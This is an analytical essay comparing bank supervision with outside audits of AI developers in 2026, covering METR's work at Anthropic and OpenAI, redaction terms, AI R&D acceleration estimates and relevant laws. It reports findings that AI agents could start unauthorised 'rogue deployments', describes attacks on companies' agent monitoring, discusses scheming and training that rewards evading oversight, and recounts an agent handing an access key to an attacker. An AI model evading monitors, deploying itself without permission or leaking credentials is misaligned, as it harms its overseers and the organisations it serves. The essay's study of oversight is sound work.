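Regulators can publish bad news about banks without causing runs. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published stress tests of the 19 largest bank holding companies and announced that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in extra capital. Markets calmed, partly because investors had feared worse and partly because the Treasury had promised to supply capital that the banks couldn't raise. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee that banks will be candid with examiners, as JPMorgan's reports to the OCC showed.

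Secrecy also protects examiners from criticism. Outsiders can't tell a strict examiner from a lax one while a bank is healthy, and they usually don't learn what examiners knew until the bank fails. The OCC now says that its own rules make it harder to hold the government accountable by limiting what the public can find out, but disclosure after 25 years would help historians more than depositors.

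The argument from bank runs is much weaker for AI, because an AI developer has no depositors who can withdraw their money overnight. A bad finding could still drive away customers or investors, but so could a bad audit opinion. The argument about candour does apply, particularly to engineers describing their own mistakes. It justifies keeping their names and words confidential, but not the evaluator's conclusions or the developer's record of fixing problems.

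### A desk without the powers

Bank examiners' continuing presence is the easiest feature to carry over to AI auditing, because a developer can grant this kind of access by contract and asking a good follow-up question takes little effort. Suppose agents' share of Larkfield's experimental compute falls from 60% to 45% in one quarter. A yearly auditor might accept the explanation that people had taken back some of the work. An evaluator who had been there in the spring might remember a meeting at which managers relabelled a group of agents' experiments as "evaluation", ask for the old labels, and find that under them the share had risen.

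Bank examiners' powers don't carry over to AI evaluators without a law. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, made this objection to Amodei's proposal in a CNBC story, which the Chinese site 凤凰网 summarised in *Anthropic提议引入"银行式监管"，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). She argued that if AI companies choose the evaluators, limit what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department. In the same story, Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but said they can find risks that the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before a release.

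Ziegler has a point, since managers who have read a warning can't later plead ignorance. But this works only while the evaluator has access to the company. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Wells Fargo, by contrast, couldn't end its examination when the Federal Reserve capped its growth.

In June, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). But a finding about AI R&D automation may concern a model that the developer uses only internally, so an examiner's powers over AI would have to cover research as well as products.

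Regulators usually guard against capture by rotating examiners. The OCC moves the lead examiner of a large bank to another post after about five years, but a new examiner takes time to learn where the bank's problems are. The Federal Reserve moved Silicon Valley Bank to a different supervisory team in 2021 because the bank had outgrown the previous one, and the Federal Reserve's review listed that transition among the reasons supervisors responded slowly.

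If an evaluator needs six months to understand Larkfield's systems, they would spend a quarter of a two-year posting learning, or a tenth of a five-year posting. AI changes faster than banking, so some of what evaluators learn would go out of date anyway, which favours shorter postings. Replacing two members of a six-person team each year would keep every posting to three years and always leave four people with at least a year's experience. A second evaluator could visit periodically, as in the alternating state and federal examinations, to check whether the resident team had grown lenient.

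## METR's assessments inside Anthropic and other AI companies, 2026

METR has none of a bank examiner's legal powers, so it has seen only what AI companies agreed to show it. It still published at least eleven assessments of particular companies' models, safety systems or written claims in 2026. In one case the company could have stopped METR from publishing anything, while in others it could only remove particular passages.

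### A pilot with four companies

METR tried out a common procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR mainly wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. METR also needed some of the data that would show how far AI has taken over research.

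Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text the model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Each also gave METR unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, although some had held that right under earlier arrangements.

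METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they couldn't have made them very robust against a company's countermeasures.

The weakest part of the procedure was that a company could withdraw for any reason, without public disclosure, until it approved the release of its information. This probably made recruitment easier, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. If Larkfield had joined, learned from its private report that its monitoring was poor, and dropped out, the public report would have covered only the companies that stayed. Even if everything in it was true, it would have made the industry look safer than it was.

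The companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR was unusually frank about why it accepted all this. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it admits that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a strong reason, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions.

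Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing if METR would have dropped a weak claim that flattered the company just as readily. I think avoiding comparisons hurts readers more, because a regulator would want to know which of the four had the worst monitoring.

### Checking Anthropic's own reports

Most of METR's other work at Anthropic began with the Risk Reports that the company publishes. In them, Anthropic argues that the dangers from its models are low, and METR checks the argument.

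In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a version with five passages that the public couldn't see, showed it a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. The same month, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. METR says the employee found several new vulnerabilities.

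METR's most critical review came in May. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support this. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its staff about the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, a poor framing and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

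Sample size matters in a survey like this. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a researcher's job. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most about 14% of the whole staff would disagree, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. If one of the 20 didn't answer, a company that reports a unanimous "no" also hides the fact that one person stayed silent and might have disagreed.

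METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before being able to automate all of it. The November assessment would examine this possibility.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It is useful to separate whether a claim is true from whether the company has shown it, because Anthropic could have used the same weak argument a year later about a much more capable model, when the conclusion might be false.

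Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original and one that anticipated the changes, and recommended that people read the first. Publishing both was a good decision, because a review of only the corrected report would have left no public record of the mistakes. In the second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR disclosed that it hadn't considered whether Anthropic was right to leave its non-public evidence out of the report. This evidence included Anthropic's internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

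METR also worked inside OpenAI. In August it published an investigation of a July incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on site and took no payment. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier episodes during training. A declared gap like this is much less harmful than a hidden one, because readers know which weeks to ask about. In October, after three weeks of testing, METR and Redwood reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

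### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year's work for one person. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

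The data went well beyond what any AI company publishes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from different stages of training, scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance to.

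For each model, METR learned the date on which most Anthropic employees could start using it. These routine records may have been among the most useful it received. Outsiders normally date a model from its public release, which may come months later or not at all. If a company takes longer to release each successive model, progress will look slower from outside than it is.

METR relied on records and staff that Anthropic provided, so it couldn't fully avoid the completeness problem. Fifteen people could contradict a misleading spreadsheet only if someone asked them about it.

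### How METR got to "about twice as fast"

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that people can compare models over a longer period than any single test allows. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

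That interval understates the real uncertainty. It allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The estimate also depends on how METR assumed difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. Under alternative assumptions, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

A made-up example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose a developer's score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. This ratio is meaningful only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. If each later point represents 0.6 times as much progress as an earlier one, the later gain equals 11.4 of the earlier points a year, and the ratio is about 1.1. If each represents 1.5 times as much, the ratio is about 2.9. More interviews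 at Anthropic wouldn't show which ratio is right, because the uncertainty is about how much progress each point on the scale represents.

METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so its own models' scores could be the better guide. The first explanation fits Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025.

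The confidential data improved the estimate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate. Data on the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress by October 2026. If the rate of progress had doubled, then without AI's help it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate.

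This is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee thought hiring was the biggest. Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

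The interviews help explain how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who voted with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work, nearly five times Kwa's central guess for the gain per researcher.

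METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. An employee who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result, and people who enjoy using a new tool may be the most eager to vote. An outsider who saw only the polls could have greatly overestimated the company's progress.

Lorica also highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding may matter more to a government deciding how urgently to act than the estimate of the current rate. It is also one of the hardest to check because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

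### What METR could say about the missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

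Anthropic said the details could speed up rival developers, a reason it later repeated to the Commons committee. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

These notices are a clear improvement on the pilot, in which some details were removed without any notice. But readers can learn from them only that evidence exists, not which conclusion it supports. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case for acceleration than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

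METR could reduce this problem by publishing two estimates, one based on all the evidence and one based only on the public part. Readers would know that the redactions hardly affected the answer if the estimates were 2.0 and 1.9, and that they were mostly trusting METR if the estimates were 2.0 and 1.3. Rivals could not use either estimate to learn how Anthropic does its research.

### A figure just under two

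In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

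The public statement was literally true, and Anthropic had a reason for its caution. METR's later guesses give the statement some support. They imply that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8 by October, although the two measures aren't quite the same. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right.

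This is probably the most concrete thing the public gained from METR's access. An outside reader compared the private and public versions and reported a difference that no benchmark could have revealed. Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting METR publish the figure, which it had the right to redact.

The exact wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses thresholds for this kind of risk. METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, was less cautious. Mowshowitz quotes her as concluding from the November report, not from her own investigation, that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If a company's duties depend on such a threshold, outsiders most need to see the number when it is described as "just below" the threshold.

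### The terms before and after October

On 15 October, two weeks before the acceleration study ended, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Readers can easily confuse its terms with those of METR's earlier work.

| Engagement | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | Internal models; unpublished information on how staff used and monitored AI | Leave silently; redact or anonymise its information |
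| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto the review; redact any part of it |
| Acceleration study, August–October | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Decline requests; redact non-public information |
| Resident team, announced 15 October | Much of what an employee can see | Require some redactions, but not veto a report |

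The review published on 20 October had the least reassuring terms, since Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had begun under the old arrangement, although the review came out after the announcement. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions.

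A reviewer who knows that a company can veto publication may soften a sentence before the company sees it, even if the company never uses the veto, and readers cannot detect this. METR's candour about the pilot suggests that the concern is realistic.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the resident team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. They have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

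Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Her point about repeatable tests applies strongly to the acceleration study, because another team couldn't repeat most of it from what METR was able to publish.

The new terms look better, but Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Details of how AI speeds up its research are among the information it most wants to protect. A resident team could therefore have much better access than the autumn study had and still be unable to publish much more about that speedup.

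### Codenames and a stolen key

METR holds secrets from several rival developers. It sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation, and labels documents and chat channels by level. At the most restricted level, only researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers. Everyone calls the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and even people who know which company made it are supposed to say "the playful-panda lab".

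Some of METR's rules cover less obvious leaks. A meeting's title may appear on the screen outside a conference room. An employee who denies having access to one company's model may reveal by elimination which model they do have, much as a firm can subtract its own sales from a published total to work out its competitors' sales. Staff could also disclose inside knowledge by betting on public prediction markets. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

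METR also asks its staff not to make sweeping comments about AI companies outside official publications, and to support any comments they make with public information only. This protects the companies' secrets, but the people who know most about a company may be less free than others to correct its misleading statements.

Two security incidents in 2026 tested METR's technical protections (METR, 2026). In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. A fault in the app silently switched off the login, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and asked one of the agents for the key that gave METR access to public models, and the agent provided it.

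Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits. METR failed to notice partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens and produce so many error messages. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill and had no spending limit. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR investigated and found that the attacker had taken only the key.

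The May incident came closer to the companies' secrets. METR was tipped off that hackers had targeted it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website, and a bug made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but it contained some data from sensitive models by mistake.

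An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR, which paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private. METR had taken the page offline early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public website from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. Its openness is reassuring up to a point. The May mistake is the more worrying of the two because METR's system depends on staff putting information in the right category, and this time someone hadn't and a stranger found the problem. Before publishing its account of its own security, METR also showed it to several AI companies, the data holders, and made minor changes to the wording.

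### Can anyone check METR's judgement?

Funding is the least serious concern about METR's independence. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations. Unlike Arthur Andersen, it therefore has no fee to lose. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

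METR depends on the companies for access and free tokens. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence, and it is debatable whether METR meets the second. The unnoticed theft suggests that METR ordinarily uses a very large amount of free computing. With its present funds, METR could probably pay for at least the tokens it uses to analyse a company's records, which would remove one easy criticism. It would still depend on the company for the records, which nobody else can provide.

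Because of that dependence, SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. METR published a critical review in May and Anthropic gave it more access in October, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this objection. But the criticism was easy for Anthropic to accept because METR agreed with the conclusion under review.

The November finding wasn't clearly unwelcome to Anthropic either. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well be pleased that its models are improving twice as fast. Its chief executive had also called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports his case. A harder test would be a finding that hurt the company and supported none of its arguments, such as proof that managers had concealed sabotage by an AI system. METR hasn't published anything of that kind about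 Anthropic, so nobody knows how the company would respond.

Cotra raised a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), six weeks before METR's report appeared. She argues that it is too early to talk about verifying AI companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions.

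Cotra gives three reasons. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they mostly learn about from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. And the public could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which would make it harder for companies to choose the friendly one. She concedes that evaluators have limited time and must allow some redactions. But she believes a careful reader of the report on the Hugging Face incident can interpret it about as well as she can, even though she was one of the investigators. Readers of the acceleration study are much less able to interpret it.

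Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. But he defended the redactions, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other laboratories, the same grounds that White gave the Commons committee.

The argument about speeding up rivals is stronger for this study than for most safety work. Any company that copies a better way to monitor agents from METR's publications becomes safer, but one that copies a better way to use agents for research speeds up, which is what Cotra and many others fear. Her first reason for transparency therefore counts against publishing some of this evidence.

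But evidence of an effect's size often reveals little about how to produce it. Larkfield could reasonably hide the method by which its agents choose experiments, but it would have a weaker case for hiding that the number of useful experiments per researcher had tripled. Readers can't tell how many of Anthropic's redactions hid methods and how many hid only the size of an effect.

The House of Commons committee has asked Anthropic for the study's full text, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would at least have legal force, though politicians may not be the best judges of training data and might leak it. A second technical team could also read the unredacted study under the same duty of secrecy as METR, then publish whether it would have reached the same estimate and how many of the redactions really concealed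 a method.

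## OpenAI's assessors, voluntary pledges and laws on outside AI audits

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations study parts of its work, a narrower arrangement than Anthropic's with METR. Both arrangements are voluntary. Laws in Europe and the United States could in principle make such access mandatory, but so far they barely cover the records that would show how fast AI research is moving.

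### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4. Across the industry, outside testers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that more time with a finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo is a safety group that studies *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It points out that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo thinks the Hugging Face incident arose too early in development for a test of the final model to have caught it.

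On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's principles for outside assessments, which include time to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four assessors on 16 November.

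| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | It can speak freely only with pre-approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
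| Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two public reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

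Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find proof or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule is meant to keep serious accusations from resting on one person's memory, which is sensible. But a monitor that was off may have left no record, and then only OpenAI could confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits its conclusions.

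METR has more freedom within a narrow scope. It can set its own priorities for the training run, sample checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and read monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have agreed only provisionally on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Each member of the team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are narrower than the ones on which a state can reject nuclear inspectors, but OpenAI still applies them to the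 people assessing it.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing refusals makes them much harder to abuse and doesn't reveal the company's secrets. It is close to the nuclear inspectors' power to report that they are "not able to verify" something.

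The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more damaging. AI R&D automation depends largely on the models a company uses internally, so a similar ban would have removed some of the most useful evidence from METR's study of Anthropic. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete findings, but the public will get only those about released models.

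None of the four projects is meant to measure how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. Apollo and METR may see relevant records, but their assignments are about misbehaviour and monitoring. Outsiders still depend on what OpenAI chooses to publish about the speed-up. Mowshowitz welcomed one such release in November, a record of how well successive OpenAI models predict text.

### How far this is from an employee's access

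Mowshowitz approves of all four choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. The objection is that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September pledge, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention. Transluce agrees about its own part and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, gave more specific criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By her reading, only two of the four assessors can talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone who isn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing.

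OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

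That is a fair defence of a pilot, since a company can't safely open every system to four new organisations in a week, but a weaker defence of the pledge. An assessor might also come across a project in Slack that nobody had put on a list.

The arrangement was in dispute within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the *initial* access and said Apollo was trying to influence a decision during ongoing talks. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to assess the intended claims. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's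 terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Chen may be right that more access was coming, but the scope matters a great deal. Suppose a model's training has ten parts, and one of them accidentally rewards the model for evading oversight. An assessor who sees one part chosen at random has a 10% chance of seeing the faulty one. If the company chooses the part, even in good faith, the chance could be zero, because its staff would naturally offer the part they understand best.

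Apollo could at least complain in public. METR's four-company pilot had let a company leave without outsiders knowing, and an assessor bound by similar secrecy might have had to accept the narrower scope quietly. It would have been better still if the agreement had set the minimum access before the announcement, when OpenAI had more reason to compromise.

Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of them, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, became the committee's chair in 2024. Appealing to him is better than appealing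 to the managers who refused the request. But the directors who serve on both boards also have a duty to the business, and without an outside arbitrator, an assessor has little leverage over them except publicity.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the three fired researchers had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling such material, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, regards the firings as evidence of what can go wrong when AI companies supervise themselves (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

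OpenAI's explanation would fit either a careless transfer of trade secrets or a warning about a danger that managers were ignoring, equally well. A company has good reason to punish only the first. Outsiders can't judge which this was closer to without knowing what the researchers shared and whether they had tried other channels.

Both companies and intermediaries need some rule against unofficial sharing. An evaluator that works with several rivals has promised each of them to control who sees its information. If a friend at one of the companies sends the evaluator a file unofficially, it comes with no confidentiality label or agreement, and the other companies may wonder what their own staff are sending.

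But an official channel is only useful if worried staff would use it. An OpenAI engineer who wants to tell Apollo about an unrecorded training run must either already be on the approved list or accept that Apollo will notify OpenAI before they have a full conversation. After watching three colleagues lose their jobs, many engineers would probably say nothing. NASA gets candid reports from pilots because it withholds their names from the regulator that could punish them, whereas Apollo's rules involve the employer from the start.

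California law wouldn't help this engineer much. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, in force since 1 January 2026, bars AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report dangers. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR or Apollo. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the state's AI safety law. An undeclared cluster of chips would rarely meet that test by itself.

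Adding accredited evaluators to the list would be a simple improvement, but the legislature would need to define "accredited" carefully. Otherwise, an employee could send secrets to almost any group that calls itself a safety organisation.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI says its pilot meets commitments it made under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but says the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. If he is right on both points, the Accord requires considerably less access than an employee has, and a company can comply by inviting assessors into a few carefully bounded projects.

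A voluntary agreement gives an evaluator no legal right to see a job log. A company that broke its commitments might lose the administration's goodwill or a government contract. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it would struggle to show that many customers had bought a chatbot subscription because of a promise about auditors. The assessors can't sue over a promise made to the White House.

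The case for relying on such promises is that government-led oversight may be worse. Faisal reports that OpenAI opposes such oversight, arguing that US agencies lack the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and that the industry can stay safe by hosting outside assessors. The concern about expertise is serious, because agencies would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. But a government can guarantee access for qualified outsiders without doing the technical work itself. The SEC requires companies to have an audit but leaves nearly all auditing to private accountants.

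### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 grants the strongest powers. Chapter V covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

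| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model (Article 92) | Developers must describe how they use third parties, but needn't hire any (section 22757.12) |
| Access | The Commission can demand documents (Article 91) and access to the model, including source code (Article 92) | Developers regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (section 22757.12) |
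| Confidential data | Officials and others applying the Act must protect trade secrets (Article 78) | Developers may redact what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can |
| False statements | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Fines of up to $1 million per violation (section 22757.15) |

Article 101 covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" supplied in answer to a request for documents. The word "incomplete" is useful because it makes leaving out a record an offence in itself. If the Commission asked Larkfield to list its computing clusters and Larkfield left one out, the Commission would still have to find the missing cluster, but it wouldn't need to prove that anything on the list was false.

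If Larkfield had annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million for one violation in California.

California does have a good rule on redactions. A developer that removes something from a document it must publish has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The attorney general could later compare the two versions. But the rule applies to the developer's own documents and not to an evaluator's report, so it wouldn't have covered Anthropic's redactions of METR's study.

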